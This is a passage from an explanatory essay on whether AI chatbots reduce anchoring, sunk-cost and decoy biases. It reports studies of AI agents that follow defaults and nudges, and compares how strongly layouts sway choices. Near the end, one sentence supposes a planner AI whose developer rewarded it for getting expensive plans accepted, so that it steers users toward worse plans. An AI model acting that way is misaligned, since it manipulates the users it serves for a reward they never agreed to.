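An AI might also point out these influences as they arise. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that began as a government nudge unit, tried this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. One had no AI, another could consult a chatbot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to message it at least once before answering each question. The fourth also had to use it, but BIT had told the model to ask questions that encouraged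 reflection instead of giving answers.

The anchoring test asked how many babies are born in the United States each day, after showing people either 100 or 50,000 as a randomly generated number. In the sunk-cost test, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Some had already paid $300 for the hotel and others only a $30 deposit. The decoy test offered a magazine online for $59 or in print and online for $125, and half the participants also saw a print-only subscription for $125. These are the effects with no AI and with compulsory advice:

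| Test | What the figure measures | No AI | Compulsory AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Gap between median estimates after the two anchors | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Sunk cost | Extra share keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 points | 16 points |
| Decoy | Fall in the share choosing the $59 subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

One chatbot reduced anchoring from about 0.48 to 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the anchor and 1 means adopting it, probably by supplying the answer. Among people who saw the low anchor, the typical estimate rose from about 600 births to nearly 9,000, close to the true figure of 9,900. Another chatbot that only encouraged reflection made no detectable difference. The result may not carry over to a manager's forecasts, such as what a new records system will cost, because the manager can't look up the answer.

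The decoy result shows that an AI can recognise a bias without correcting it. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot could identify the print-only subscription as a decoy that pushes people towards the $125 bundle, but it then called the bundle the most logical choice on a direct comparison. Without the decoy, it sometimes described the bundle's price as an anchor and favoured the cheap subscription. So its advice depended on whether the decoy was present, and more people's choices did too.

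The improvement on sunk costs was no longer detectable once people lost access to the chatbot. The researchers gave everyone two new problems to solve without it, one with a decoy among gym memberships and one with a cinema ticket already bought for a film with terrible reviews. The groups did not differ detectably on either. BIT did not retest anchoring, so nobody knows whether that gain would have lasted. A few minutes with a chatbot is very little training, but the sunk-cost result suggests that people may need the help while they are choosing.

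Compulsory use of the AI also raised the typical participant's time from six minutes to almost ten. That may be why 94 percent of the group without the AI finished, compared with 70 percent of the group that had to take advice and 65 percent of the group that had to reflect. People who finished differed from those who quit, and BIT calculates that in the worst case the uneven dropout could substantially shrink some of these effects or reverse them.

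### Sending an AI to choose

A busy manager might also have a second AI compare the planner's proposals. This helps only if the second AI is less easily influenced than she is. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 language models with people in a game of choosing between baskets of prizes. The contents were hidden at first, and players lost two points for each value they revealed. In some rounds, the game offered a default basket. It was the one with the most prizes, so it was usually a decent choice.

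People chose that basket 51 percent of the time when it was not the default and 88 percent when it was. Most models chose it about as often as people did when it was not the default, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models chose it every time it was the default. The strongest reasoning models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ detectably from people. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

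Accepting every default was reasonable in this game when the defaults were good, since almost all the models earned at least as much as people did. But when the game suggested a basket at random, many models took the suggestion much more often than people did, and most earned less as a result. Someone who tested an AI only with good defaults would see excellent scores and miss the problem.

More computation made GPT-5 less likely to accept defaults. It accepted the default 99 percent of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, but on its medium setting it did so less often than people did. The medium setting cost more than a hundred times as much.

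Reasoning doesn't protect against every cue either. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), 3,600 AI agents built on six newer models bought groceries in a simulated online shop. High reasoning lowered the share of agents that kept a preselected product from 92 to 86 percent, but raised the share that chose a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction from 96 to 98 percent. The label does give a reason to prefer the product, so following it may be sensible if the shop is honest.

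The most extreme results come from decision models, a new kind of AI that is fast and cheap to run because it picks from a list of options without writing any text. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in a similar shop with two products in each category. The models chose the preselected product 97.5 to 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 47 to 49 percent for the same products when nothing was preselected.

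The second figure doesn't mean that the models had no preferences, contrary to what Kaltenpoth and colleagues suggest. Each product in a pair was the target in half of the runs, so even a model that always bought the same brand would have chosen the target half the time. Because of this design, a model that takes the preselected product 97.5 percent of the time chooses a given product, on average, 97.5 percent of the time when it is preselected and 2.5 percent when its rival is. Preselection therefore raises a product's share of choices by 95 percentage points or more, compared with 27 to 30 points for an average default in experiments with people. The researchers also shuffled the products in every run, but this did not weaken the default.

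A manager who delegates the comparison should therefore not let the second AI work from the planner's screen. Software can copy the plans into plain text, remove the tick and any "recommended" label, and submit the plans several times in different orders. The second AI then has no default to accept, and the manager can see whether its preference changes with the order. Its choice will still depend on the planner's wording and figures.

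### If no presentation is neutral

Johnson and colleagues argue that no presentation is neutral, and Carroll and colleagues say that design choices in pensions "cannot be avoided". Someone could therefore object that trying to weaken the influence of presentation is pointless, because a developer who removes one influence only makes room for another.

The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Presentations can't be neutral, but they differ in how far people's choices depend on them, and developers can measure the difference. Suppose a developer tests two layouts on problems where one plan is known to be better, and marks one of the two plans at random. The first layout marks it with a small note, and the second ticks it and folds the other plan away. These invented figures are the percentages of users who choose the better plan:

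| Layout | Better plan marked | Worse plan marked | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small note | 80 | 70 | 10 points |
| Tick, other plan folded away | 95 | 45 | 50 points |

Both layouts affect what people choose, but the second has five times the effect. The comparison makes sense only if both layouts offer the same plans and describe them accurately. Otherwise a developer could eliminate the presentation effect by showing a single plan, which everyone would have to choose.

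The layout with the larger effect is sometimes the better one. If the planner marks the better plan nine times in ten, 79 percent of users will choose well with the small note and 90 percent with the tick. If it marks the better plan only three times in ten, perhaps because its developer rewarded it for getting expensive plans accepted, the figures are 73 and 60 percent. The two layouts do equally well when the planner is right 62.5 percent of the time. A user who can't check the planner's record can't tell whether it is right more often than that, but she can see that a bad planner would do her much less harm with the small note.
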